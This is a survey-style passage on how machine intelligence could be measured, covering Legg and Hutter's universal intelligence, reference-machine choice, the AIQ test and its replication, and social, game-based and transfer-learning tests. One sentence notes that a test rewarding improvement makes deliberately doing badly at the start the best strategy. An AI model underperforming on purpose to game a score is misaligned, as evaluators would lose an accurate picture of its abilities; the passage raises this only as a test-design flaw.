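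A toy example shows why. An agent makes two presses, each on one of two buttons, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each press. The first reward depends on the first press and the second on both presses, so an environment is defined by six rewards, two for the first step and four for the second. This gives 2⁶ = 64 possible environments, and each of the six rewards is 1 in exactly half of them. Learning does not help, because among the environments that give the same first reward, the second reward is still 1 in half, whichever button the agent presses. Every agent, however clever, therefore averages 0.5 per step when the environments are weighted equally.

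Hibbard proves a more general result for environments with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard notes that, according to the second law of thermodynamics, the physical universe never repeats a state either. People can still learn in it because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which the past is some guide to the future, and Hibbard thinks this is the real attraction of Kolmogorov complexity.

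Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, use the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to Υ because its weights are unequal. They are correct, but this means that unequal weights are essential to the measure.

Decision theory, the framework that Dominitz and Manski prefer, begins with dominance, a comparison that needs no weights. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no agent dominates any other over the class of all computable environments. Suppose two agents react differently to the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that reacts like the first and 0 forever to any other. Another does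 the same for agents that react like the second. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, so ranking them requires weights.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, tries to replace weights with an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more in it. If the number of environments is finite, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any voting rule that meets two modest conditions makes a single environment a dictator. Infinitely many environments allow fairer rules, but nobody can write one down explicitly. Under these rules, no finite set of votes can change the result. The election avoids the bias towards a few simple environments, but it makes testing impossible, because an examiner who tested two agents in a million environments would still have learned nothing about which one wins.

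### How far the reference machine can change a score

Someone who accepts 2^(−K) must still choose a reference machine. If switching machines changes K by at most c bits, it multiplies or divides each weight by at most 2^c. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for a string a million bits long, but the environments that dominate Υ have very short programs, and among those a few bits can matter a great deal. Suppose that on another machine the two environments in the opening example swap complexities, a change of three bits each. A's score falls from 0.225 to about 0.028 and B's rises from 0.181 to about 0.269, which puts B ahead of A.

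The programming language used as the reference machine affects how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Veness note that Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure. A programmer who wanted to raise an agent's score would work on its performance in whichever kind of environment had more weight.

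Hibbard shows how far this can go. For any environment μ and any small number ε, there is a reference machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

Every agent's universal intelligence is thus within ε of half its reward in one environment of the designer's choice. The proof constructs the machine from an ordinary one. Choose a whole number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε, and let the new machine treat programs as follows:

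- If the program is the single bit 1, the machine runs μ.
- If it starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1, the machine runs forever and produces nothing.
- If it starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine removes them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.

The new machine can still run every program, so it is universal. The environment μ now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2. All other environments need n + 1 extra bits, which reduces their combined weight to less than ε.

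Suppose ε = 0.001, so that n = 10 is enough, and μ is a game of chess against a fixed opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win. If Deep Blue wins nine games out of ten, it scores at least 0.45. An agent that wins half of them scores less than 0.251, even if perfect in every other environment. Legg and Hutter expected Deep Blue's universal intelligence to be very low, and although it would be on most machines, it is close to the maximum on this one.

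An agent may not need intelligence to do well in the favoured environment. Alexander proves that in any single environment without randomness, an agent that ignores its observations and rewards can match any other agent by repeating that agent's actions. If the chess opponent always replies to the same moves in the same way, an agent that replays the winning moves from one game will win every time. On Hibbard's machine, this agent would score at least 0.5, and no agent could reach 0.501.

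Leike and Hutter, the second of whom had helped devise Υ, obtained still more extreme results. A designer can give one environment almost all the weight, for example 99.9%, and make every reward in it depend on the agent's first action. The action that AIXI would choose leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI has the highest possible Υ under its own weights, but under these new weights it scores at most 0.001. Any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

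The weights can also make almost any behaviour look intelligent. To favour an agent that does nothing, the designer gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. Doing nothing then scores within ε of the best possible policy. Leike and Hutter call such a weighting a "dogmatic prior". An AIXI built with these weights will also do nothing, because it expects to lose too much reward by acting, and so it never discovers that the penalty isn't real. A badly chosen machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes in programs that just predict, but this guarantee doesn't extend to agents that act.

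Another choice of machine gives all agents the same score. Suppose that sessions last m steps and each action is a 0 or a 1. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and the machine flips the agent's action wherever the bit is 1. All 2^m patterns of flips have the same weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. People and Q-learning would therefore have the same Υ over the class of all computable environments, whatever their abilities.

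### Would a simple reference machine be enough?

Legg and Hutter foresaw part of the problem and proposed limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for instance by limiting how many internal states and symbols it uses. They expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also thought the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice.

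This reply works only if the limit excludes the bad machines, and Leike and Hutter's figures help to check that. The machine on which all agents tie needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program. That is 350 bits for a session of 350 steps, the length of the test that people took, so a limit of 100 bits would exclude it. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. If ε is 0.001, it needs only 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The ordinary machine can imitate it with a program not much longer than the descriptions of the ordinary machine and the favoured policy combined, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Hibbard's machine needs 11 extra bits in the chess example. A limit loose enough to admit several ordinary programming languages would probably also admit the dogmatic machine and Hibbard's.

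The limit is also circular, because it measures a machine's simplicity on another machine that somebody has already chosen. Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by considering all universal machines together. He defined a random walk among them that was more likely to move from one machine to another the more easily the first could imitate the second. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could count as the natural ones, but Müller found that no such pattern exists.

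A more promising defence is that Hibbard's and Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, and nobody would choose them by accident. Their existence does not show that switching between sensible machines would change which agents rank as more intelligent. Legg and Veness add that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments, which suggests that practice might also reduce the problem for weaker agents.

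Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe most of the physical world. Legg and Veness consider a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Either would probably make scores more relevant to life outside the test. But building in space would also help agents that already have a sense of it, as people and most animals do. Λone's designers tried to remove this kind of advantage. It is hard to design a machine that resembles our world without favoring creatures adapted to it.

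### Random programs as an intelligence test

Legg and Veness began to investigate empirically how much sensible reference machines disagree, using their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test. The test's reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Two move a pointer left or right along a tape of cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, one reads an input, one writes an output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number. A computer can write programs in this language by picking symbols at random until it picks the one that ends the program.

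Each program is an environment. In every round, it can read the agent's recent actions, and it outputs a reward from −100 to 100, followed by an observation. In one very simple environment, the program copies the agent's latest action into the reward, so the agent only has to find the action that gives the highest reward and repeat it.

Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it at random, so an agent's plain average over the sample favours short programs without explicit weights, and the examiner never has to calculate K. The average estimates a close variant of Υ, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest. The test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps in a round. It also runs each remaining program a second time with the rewards reversed, which gives a random agent an expected score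 of 0.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, with 10,000 programs per test for all but the much slower MC-AIXI. They tuned the settings of the learning agents and reported the best results. In sessions of 100,000 steps the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which picks its actions by chance.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
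3. Basic Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a version of Q-learning that also gives credit to earlier actions when a reward arrives.
5. HLQ(λ), which is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI.

They had expected this order. MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently as they increased its planning effort, which is reassuring because more planning should help an agent pursue its goals.

Legg and Veness then modified the BF reference machine. They replaced its five symbols with 2, 10 or 20, gave it more room for observations, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computing time. Learning took longer when there were more possible actions or observations, but the results were otherwise much the same. They took some hope from this, and from BF being the first and only reference machine they had tried. Still, these variations are all versions of one language,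 so environments that are easy to write in one will mostly be easy to write in the others. A test based on something like Lisp would be a stricter check, and they agreed that other machines were needed.

Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness did not find programs with fewer than five symbols very interesting, and once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

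### What the replication found

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with new random programs and reported first results in slides. The table, from Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives each agent's best score in the replication minus its best score in the original, so a negative number means the agent scored lower in the replication.

| Agent | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
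|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Basic Q-learning | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 | −0.1 | −4.3 |

The margins of error for the first four agents are about 0.6 or 0.7 points, so some of the differences are larger than chance would explain, but the differences are small and the agents ranked in the same order. MC-AIXI, with margins of just under 2 points, did better than the original in short sessions and worse in long ones, probably because Legg and Veness had not reported its exact settings.

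Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings for MC-AIXI. In sessions of 100,000 steps, those that looked only one step ahead averaged about 40 points, and those that looked further ahead averaged about 49. Averages for groups of similar settings ranged from about 27 to 52, a wider gap than those between the best scores of different algorithms. MC-AIXI's AIQ therefore depends on its settings, and ranking algorithms by their best scores partly measures how thoroughly somebody has searched for good settings.

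The second mismatch matters more for the reference machine. When Vadinský changed the number of symbols, which also changes the number of possible actions, the order of the agents changed. All scores except Freq's fell as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's fell most. The falling scores fit the original report that learning took longer, but the new order does not. Vadinský suggests that the settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol machine. If so, better tuning might restore the original order, but the results also show that a small change to the machine can favour one agent over another. Changing the room for observations did not significantly change average scores and affected only MC-AIXI's place in the order.

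The full paper, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), concludes that the test is reliable on the whole, but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. The small differences between agents may mean that the environments are not yet complex enough. The earlier slides raise a related doubt about the random programs. In some, the reward depends only on chance, and others provide no observations or overwrite the agent's action with a random number. Environments with purely random rewards cannot distinguish between agents, no matter how much of the sample they make up.

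### What the expected order proves

Getting six agents in the right order is less impressive than the 720 possible orders make it sound. Three of the six are versions of Q-learning, and the random agent's score of 0 is built into the test. That leaves three kinds of learning agent, which can be ordered in only six ways.

The expectation also came from the same theory as the test. Legg and Hutter had compared a series of simple agents in theory, each of which could do everything the previous one could and more. One of their environments rewards an agent for alternating between two actions. An agent that ignores its previous action cannot learn this, but one with a slightly longer memory can. Gaining such an ability should increase an agent's reward in any broad sample of environments, so if Q-learning had scored below Freq, the most likely cause would have been a programming error or a very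 odd sample. The result is good evidence that the AIQ test does roughly what its designers intended. Legg and Veness claim little more, writing that no empirical test can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct".

Λone had a similar early success, putting four programs in a plausible order before it failed to place people above Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo concluded that such tests may distinguish agents of the same kind without placing very different agents, such as people and machines, on a correct scale. The agents in the AIQ experiments are all of one kind in this sense, because programmers designed every one except the random agent to collect rewards in this sort of loop.

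Later results with stronger algorithms are harder to interpret. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two agents based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks in place of a table. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning, although they differed a lot after short training. Neural networks can learn from camera images, where a table would need a separate row for almost every picture. The similar maximum scores could mean that this ability doesn't make an agent more intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition, or that the random programs are too simple to need what the networks can do.

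Giving the AIQ test to people might help to decide whether it is valid, but it is hardly practical. At four seconds per action, a session of 100,000 steps would take 111 hours for just one of thousands of environments. The ranking that supports the test, with MC-AIXI first, appears only in sessions too long for a person to complete.

### Measuring the environments instead of sampling them

Some researchers prefer to choose environments deliberately. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object that random sampling rarely produces complex environments, that the sampled programs may have little to do with real problems, and that an examiner cannot tell which abilities each program tests. Their framework, also abbreviated AIQ, starts from existing tests and measures how complex each one is and how much it differs from the others.

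The second measurement accounts for similarity between tests, which the 2^(−K) weighting does not. If a collection contains nine mazes and one word puzzle, a plain average mostly measures performance on mazes. Pereyda and Holder place each test in a space whose dimensions represent different kinds of ability. More complex tests lie further from the origin, and similar tests lie in similar directions. The tests define a shape, the agent's results shrink it, and the remaining volume is the agent's score. A tenth maze would add little volume because it would lie close to the other nine.

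They define the complexity of a test μ by what it takes to solve it:

C(μ) = ∫₀¹ MDL(π_min(V, μ)) dV

Here π_min(V, μ) is the simplest agent that reaches performance V on the test, and MDL is the length of that agent's shortest description. If a 10-bit agent can reach any performance up to 0.5 and anything higher takes a 50-bit agent, the complexity is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30. The intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward gets a complexity close to zero, although it is very complex in Legg and Hutter's sense.

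This approach can reverse the ranking in the opening example. Suppose the two environments test completely different abilities, so they lie at right angles to each other, at distances of 2 and 5 from the origin. With only two dimensions, the volume is the area of a triangle. Agent B's results shrink the sides to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 1.0 × 5 = 5, which gives an area of 3. Agent A has a side of length zero, so its area is zero. The same failure barely lowered A's score under 2^(−K), and reducing the score to zero may be too harsh on an agent with one missing ability.

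Pereyda and Holder illustrate their measures on simple domains and leave large modern tasks to future work. Their framework also still depends on the designer's choices. Nobody can compute the shortest description of the simplest successful agent, so Pereyda and Holder have to approximate it with some standard type of agent, and they warn that a bad choice of agent could make the measurements highly inaccurate. This is much like the problem of choosing a reference machine. For the number of dimensions, they cite research that suggests eight to ten broad kinds of ability, and perhaps more than twenty. That research builds on the work of the psychologist John Carroll, who derived the categories from tests of people, so the categories may not cover abilities that only machines or other animals have.

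## Richer environments as a remedy: games, carried-over learning and other agents

Reweighting environments cannot help if none of them requires the abilities at which people excel. After people and Q-learning tied, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues asked for environments that could reveal the full potential of intelligence. Some researchers have added other agents, some have replaced random programs with games, and some have arranged tasks so that learning in one helps in the next.

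### The missing company

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues criticize the universal distribution, the 2^(−K) weighting, because it puts most of the weight on simple tasks, and a very simple program can beat the cleverest person at many of those. A designer could exclude all tasks below some level of complexity, but the level would be arbitrary.

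The other fault would remain even then, because a random program almost never contains another agent. The environment's program would have to include the code for a second learner, and 100 bits of such code would divide the environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare this to testing agents for life on Mars. They cite a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and others, in which children and chimpanzees were about equally good at dealing with space, quantities and causes, but children were better at dealing with others, which a test without other agents would not measure.

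This is a good argument that universal tests under-represent intelligence, but a weaker explanation of why people tied with Q-learning. Children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks because both species are fairly good at them, whereas Q-learning's table of values doesn't represent quantity or cause. Environments that required reasoning about quantity or cause might separate people from Q-learning even without other agents.

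Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reject the idea of adding other agents by copying the surroundings of human adults or small children. The resulting measure would again be centred on humans, they argue, and would be useless for agents far above the human level.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

They propose instead to define intelligence as success among agents that have themselves been successful. They call the formal version the Darwin-Wallace distribution, after the two discoverers of natural selection.

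It begins with a base environment μ that has room for m agents. All agents have the same possible actions, observations and rewards, which amounts to giving them identical bodies, and the environment must treat them all alike. Its probability, p_E(μ), is the usual 2^(−K(μ)). An agent π is also a program, so it gets a probability of the same form:

p_A(π) = 2^(−K(π))

The environment and the agents are independent draws, so the probability of a particular starting combination is a product:

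p_S(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = p_E(μ) · p_A(π₁) · … · p_A(πₘ)

A 10-bit environment with two 5-bit agents and one 8-bit agent has a probability of 2^(−28), or about one in 270 million. Very simple agents dominate at this stage.

The agents then interact. Each agent's fitness is R, its average reward so far, which lies between −1 and 1. At every step it may die, with a probability that falls as R rises:

d = δ · (1 − R)/2 + ε

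Here δ sets how much rewards affect survival, and ε is the small risk of dying that even a perfect agent faces at each step. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 0.8 has a 2% chance of dying at each step, and one with an average of −0.6 has a 9% chance. A new agent replaces each one that dies.

At each step, the environment also has a fixed probability c of being replaced by a new one drawn from p_E while the agents stay, so an agent that has adapted only to one environment loses its advantage. The aim is to favour agents that are good at living with other agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave out reproduction, inheritance and mutation because this aim doesn't require them.

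After i steps, a given place in the population holds agent π with some probability q_i(π). The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i puts these probabilities in place of the starting ones:

p_i(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = p_E(μ) · q_i(π₁) · … · q_i(πₘ)

At degree 0, this distribution is the same as p_S. Using it instead of the universal distribution gives a different definition of intelligence for each choice of i and m, and higher values make the definition more social.

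How much selection can raise an agent's probability depends on where the replacements come from, which the definition doesn't specify. If they are drawn from the original p_A and ε is above zero, no agent's probability can exceed (δ + ε)/ε times its starting value, because even the fittest agents keep dying and their replacements are no better on average than the original agents. In the example this factor is 11, equivalent to shortening an agent's program by less than four bits, so an agent that needs a 100-bit program would remain almost as improbable as before.

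If the replacements come from the current q_i instead, success compounds. The agent with the 2% risk gains about 7% per step on the one with the 9% risk, and could make up a handicap of 100 bits in about a thousand steps. Only this version can fill environments with capable agents, and only in theory, because a real simulation would first have to find the 100-bit program by chance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues regard the distribution as a way of thinking about intelligence rather than something to compute.

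### Certified agents

For practical use, they suggest selecting agents by testing them. An examiner puts a first generation of agents into a range of environments and records their average rewards. The examiner then keeps most of the agents that did well, removes most of those that did badly, and adds new candidates. Agents certified at one level serve as the other agents in the test for the next level. The procedure needs no language or human opponents, so it could in principle continue beyond human ability.

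Using intelligent agents to measure intelligence is not formally circular, because the examiner can fill the first test with agents whose intelligence nobody has measured, and each later test depends only on the results of earlier ones. But errors can pass from one test to the next. If the first test resembles Λone, which failed to rank people above Q-learning, the agents that do well on it may be good at something other than intelligence.

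Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognise part of this problem. A highly intelligent agent might do worse than a lesser one at a low level, but they reply that it could enter again at a higher level and eventually find its right place. This helps a single agent if somebody keeps re-entering it, but not if the whole ladder selects for the wrong thing, such as skill at exploiting a habit that most of the certified agents share. The ladder could then rank agents sensibly by that skill, as tennis matches rank players by their skill at tennis, without measuring intelligence.

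### Learning algorithms in company

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, took a first practical step by putting several agents together in 100 nine-cell environments from Λ, the class in which Good and Evil leave rewards in cells. Three of the six agents had appeared in the project's earlier experiments. These were the random agent, the trivial follower, which chases Good, and the oracle, which is given Good's next move. The others were Q-learning and two of its relatives, SARSA and QV-learning. SARSA corrects its table using the action it takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action. QV-learning keeps a second table with a value for each state. The researchers had tuned all three learners to work alone.

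Agents in the same cell split its reward. In the competitive sessions, each agent kept what it collected, and in the cooperative sessions, every agent received the group's average.

| Agents present | Rewards | Steps | Average rewards of the learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Own | 10,000 | Approaching the follower's, which was just above 0.5 |
| All six | Competitive | 10,000 | About as low as the random agent's |
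| Three learners and the random agent | Competitive | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learners | Competitive | 100,000 | Nearly 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |
| Three learners | Cooperative | 100,000 | Slightly better overall, with SARSA gaining most |
| Two Q-learning agents against two SARSA agents | Shared within each team | 100,000 | About 0.13 for the better member of a team, near 0 for the other |

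When the agents were tested alone, the oracle came first and the follower second, followed by the learners, which scored close together, and then the random agent. When all six competed, the oracle and the follower kept their places, but the learners scored about the same as the random agent. In the long sessions, learners that had been almost equal alone had different scores, and the gaps depended on whether they competed or cooperated.

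The learners' performance collapsed largely because the other agents enlarged the table, as in the project's earlier trial with several agents. Social skill had little to do with it. The table grows from 648 possible arrangements for a learner on its own to about 38 million for one with five other agents, and in 10,000 steps the learner can see at most 10,000 of them. An agent that moves at random enlarges the table as much as an intelligent one does. The learners did better without the random agent, but they also had ten times as many steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change helped.

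The comparison of teams also has a weakness. The Q-learning and SARSA teams did not differ significantly, but the two members of each team differed widely. However, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had sorted the members by their results, which would produce some gap even between agents of equal ability.

Adding agents also upset the balance of Λ, which was designed so that a random agent would average 0. With five other agents collecting most of the positive rewards, the random agent averaged slightly less than 0, so a score of 0 no longer meant chance performance.

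Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought that repeating the comparison of people and learning algorithms in one of these environments would be extremely informative, but they did not do it. They guessed that people would cope and the algorithms would do very badly. That result would restore the expected ranking of people above algorithms, but it would be hard to interpret. People might win because they understood what the other agents were doing, or only because they could ignore a moving symbol. To find out which, an examiner would need a second condition in which the other agents moved at random. If people's lead were just as large there, it would not be a sign of social intelligence.

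### Scores that depend on the other players

A test that includes other agents also needs a rule for choosing them. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) accept that social intelligence is therefore relative to the other agents present. They note that lions are good at predicting the movements of zebras but may be less good with other animals. They also define social intelligence by results, so a generous and outgoing agent that earns little reward doesn't count as socially intelligent.

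A year later, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, set out everything on which such a score depends:

Υ = Σ w_M(μ) · Σ w_S(i, μ) · Σ w_L(l) · R_i(μ[l])

The sums run over environments μ, positions i within each environment, and line-ups l of agents. R_i(μ[l]) is the expected result of the agent in position i when line-up l plays in environment μ. This formula has three sets of weights to justify, compared with one in Legg and Hutter's measure.

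The weights given to different line-ups of opponents can alone determine how agents rank. Suppose agent A averages 0.8 against beginners and 0.1 against experts, while agent B averages 0.5 and 0.4. If three-quarters of the opponents are beginners, A ranks higher, with 0.625 to B's 0.475. If three-quarters are experts, B ranks higher, with 0.425 to A's 0.275. There may be no fact about which agent is stronger, because three agents can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The certification ladder has the same weakness, since an agent's level may depend on which other agents took the test.

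Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe two ways in which a social test can be invalid. It can be too specific, so that a specialist does well without much general social ability, or too general, so that other abilities affect the result. These are close to Messick's two threats to validity, and fixing one can easily make the other worse. A team in a simulated football match has many chances to cooperate, but it may lose because its players can't aim.

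### Games drawn from a description language

Many games share this dependence on opponents, but they have the advantage of being designed to be worth learning. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose drawing a test's environments from a game description language, in which every valid text defines a game with moves, observations and a score. They measure a game's complexity with a version of Kt that uses the description as written, which avoids having to search for the shortest one.

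If a game has a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts towards the game's complexity. Chess against Deep Blue therefore gets much less weight than chess against a simple beginner's program, although beating Deep Blue would be far stronger evidence of ability. For games in which the test-takers play one another, Schaul and colleagues suggest a ranking like the Elo ratings of chess players, and admit that this ranking is less objective.

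Their most useful idea for a test of learning is to divide each session into two phases. Rewards in the first phase don't count, and the agent decides when to move to the second, after which it can't go back. If the patient agent in Legg and Hutter's example could do its 80 rounds of exploration in the first phase, it would score 1.0 to the hasty agent's 0.9, even in a short session. An agent that works out its moves in advance could skip the first phase.

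The choice of language brings back the problem of the reference machine. The rules of noughts and crosses take up two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. But a game's weight depends on the length of its description relative to those of other games in the same language. Some languages also leave out most games. One that Schaul and colleagues describe can express only games similar to Pac-Man.

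Schaul and colleagues also consider the objection that most randomly drawn games will be meaningless. They answer that all agents will fail the impossible games and nearly all will master the trivial ones, so the ranking will depend on the interesting games. This holds for games in which every agent gets the same score, but not for the simple games that worried Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, at which a small program does slightly better than a person. There could be a great many of these games, and Schaul and colleagues sketched a test without results that would show how common they are.

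### Games that people choose to play

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead select games according to human taste. Ideally, they would sample from all the games that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. They point out that a universal distribution, by contrast, would consist mostly of games that nobody would build or want to play. Hernández-Orallo, who proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution fifteen years earlier, is a co-author.

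The researchers started with games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, keeping those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that were playable within a few minutes, had a measurable score and needed little specialised knowledge, which excluded poker. Another model rewrote 100 of them as small browser games, and people played these and asked for corrections. Rewriting the games avoids copyright problems and makes it less likely that the exact version is in a model's training data.

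Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven AI models that process images and text played all 100 games. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after each second of play while they processed recent screenshots, updated their notes and chose their next moves. With the median person's score set at 100, the best model averaged 8.5. All the models came from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so this figure is out of date.

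The figure of 8.5% of human level is less exact than it sounds, because it also depends on the method of averaging. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean and raised any score below 1 to 1. All the models scored close to zero on 30–40% of the games, and on most of the others they reached perhaps 10–30% of the human level. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8, but an ordinary average of nearly 17. If the minimum were 0.1 and the 35 low scores fell to it, the geometric mean would be less than 4. People would be well ahead by any of these methods.

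The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that needed little coordination, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. A test of intelligence should cover these abilities, and Λone covered them poorly.

Human bias is harder to rule out. People design games around what other people find learnable and fun, and anyone who has played a few knows that coins are usually good and spikes are usually bad. The designers of Λone had refused to mark Evil with a skull and crossbones for this reason. Ying and colleagues say they aim to measure "human-like general intelligence", and a human bias is acceptable for that purpose. It would be a serious fault in a universal test, because a crow might fail these games through lack of intelligence or just because they were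 designed for humans.

This proposal comes closest in this section to repeating the anYnt comparison, because people and machines played the same games, as they also do in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. But Q-learning was not tested, and the scale was different. People did better, but the games were made by people for people, so we would expect that result whether or not the scores measure intelligence in general.

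Evidence on how people and machines choose their moves can help show whether their scores have a common cause. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues compared people learning new games in a brain scanner with several kinds of AI system. These included model-free reinforcement learning, the family that includes Q-learning, and a large reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem before it answers. The reasoning model behaved most like the people while they were discovering how a game worked. Its internal activity also predicted activity in brain areas associated with theory-based reasoning about ten times better than the other systems' did. These results don't prove that the model and the people reason in the same way, but they are more relevant to whether there is a common cause than another table of scores would be.

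### Tasks that build on one another

In Λone, knowing one exercise's layout or pattern did not help with the next because the exercises were drawn independently, which the theory does not require. If two environments take 20 bits each to describe and are drawn independently, the pair has a weight of 2^(−40). If an examiner instead draws the whole sequence as one program, and the second environment is a variation on the first that takes only 5 more bits to describe, the pair has a weight of about 2^(−25), or 32,768 times that of a pair with nothing in common. A universal distribution over sequences would therefore give related tasks a substantial share of the weight.

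Recent tests of carried-over learning use more practical material and are meant for agents based on language models. The hard part of designing them is showing that earlier experience caused a later success. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps the later test the same and varies what comes before it. In one of its three settings, the agent solves mysteries by questioning a partner who knows the answer. Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of the models that gained most, scored 12.57 points higher on the same stories when earlier mysteries came first. Every model still did far worse than it could with hints.

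A better score on a repeated task may only mean that the agent has memorised the steps. *SEA-Eval* (2026) therefore tests whether strategies transfer to other tasks, and inserts unrelated tasks between repetitions to check whether the agent retains what it learned. *PATH-Bench* (2026) orders tasks by how they are related, because a random order makes it difficult to see which earlier tasks help and which interfere. It estimates the relation between two tasks from the effect of giving a language model one worked example. This suits tests of language models, but two tasks that are related for a model may not be related for a person, let alone an ape.

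Prior knowledge is a particular problem for these tests because a model that can already do the work has little room to improve. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which uses professional tasks, describes a benchmark called SkillFlow in which agents start without any stored skills and collect them as they work. But a language model that starts with an empty collection still has everything it learned in training, whereas a Q-learning agent with a fresh table has no prior knowledge.

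The way a gain is defined can change the ranking. If one agent improves from 40 to 60 points out of 100 and another from 90 to 95, the first has gained four times as many points, but the second has eliminated half of its errors and the first only a third. Schaul and colleagues had earlier pointed out a simpler problem, which is that if a test rewards improvement, the best strategy is to do as badly as possible at the start. Their two-phase session prevents this by ignoring the early scores, but it then measures final performance, which also depends on what the agent knew beforehand.

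These benchmarks compare AI agents with one another, or with the same agents given different experience, so they do not repeat the comparison with people. An examiner could repeat it with a version of Λone whose exercises build on one another. Half of the people and half of the Q-learning runs would do a series of unrelated exercises first. The difference between the two halves would measure how much each kind of agent had carried over, apart from its starting ability.

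## Difficulty as a remedy: adaptive tests and ability profiles

The weighting 2^(−K) gives the simplest environments nearly all the influence on a score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments carry roughly 95% of the weight, so a genius who did badly at simple things would get a low score. One remedy is to replace these environments with richer ones, such as games or environments that contain other agents. Another is to keep the environments and change how the test collects and combines results. The test can match the difficulty of the tasks to the test-taker, or record how success falls as the tasks get harder. Both methods need a measure of difficulty.

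### Complex environments can be easy

An environment can have a long program and still be easy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two actions in which a single sequence of actions leads to a complicated region and everything else is simple. If that sequence is ten actions long, an agent that acts at random has one chance in 1,024 of finding it, and otherwise sees only a simple world. Another of their environments shows no pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats itself forever. Its program has to store all 1,000 steps, but an agent with a good memory will have no trouble.

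They still held that a difficult environment must have high complexity, but even this is doubtful if difficulty includes the effort of working out what to do. As they note, Go has simpler rules than chess, but play becomes very elaborate.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) instead measures difficulty in terms of agents' policies, the rules they use to choose actions. An environment counts as easy if many simple policies do well in it.

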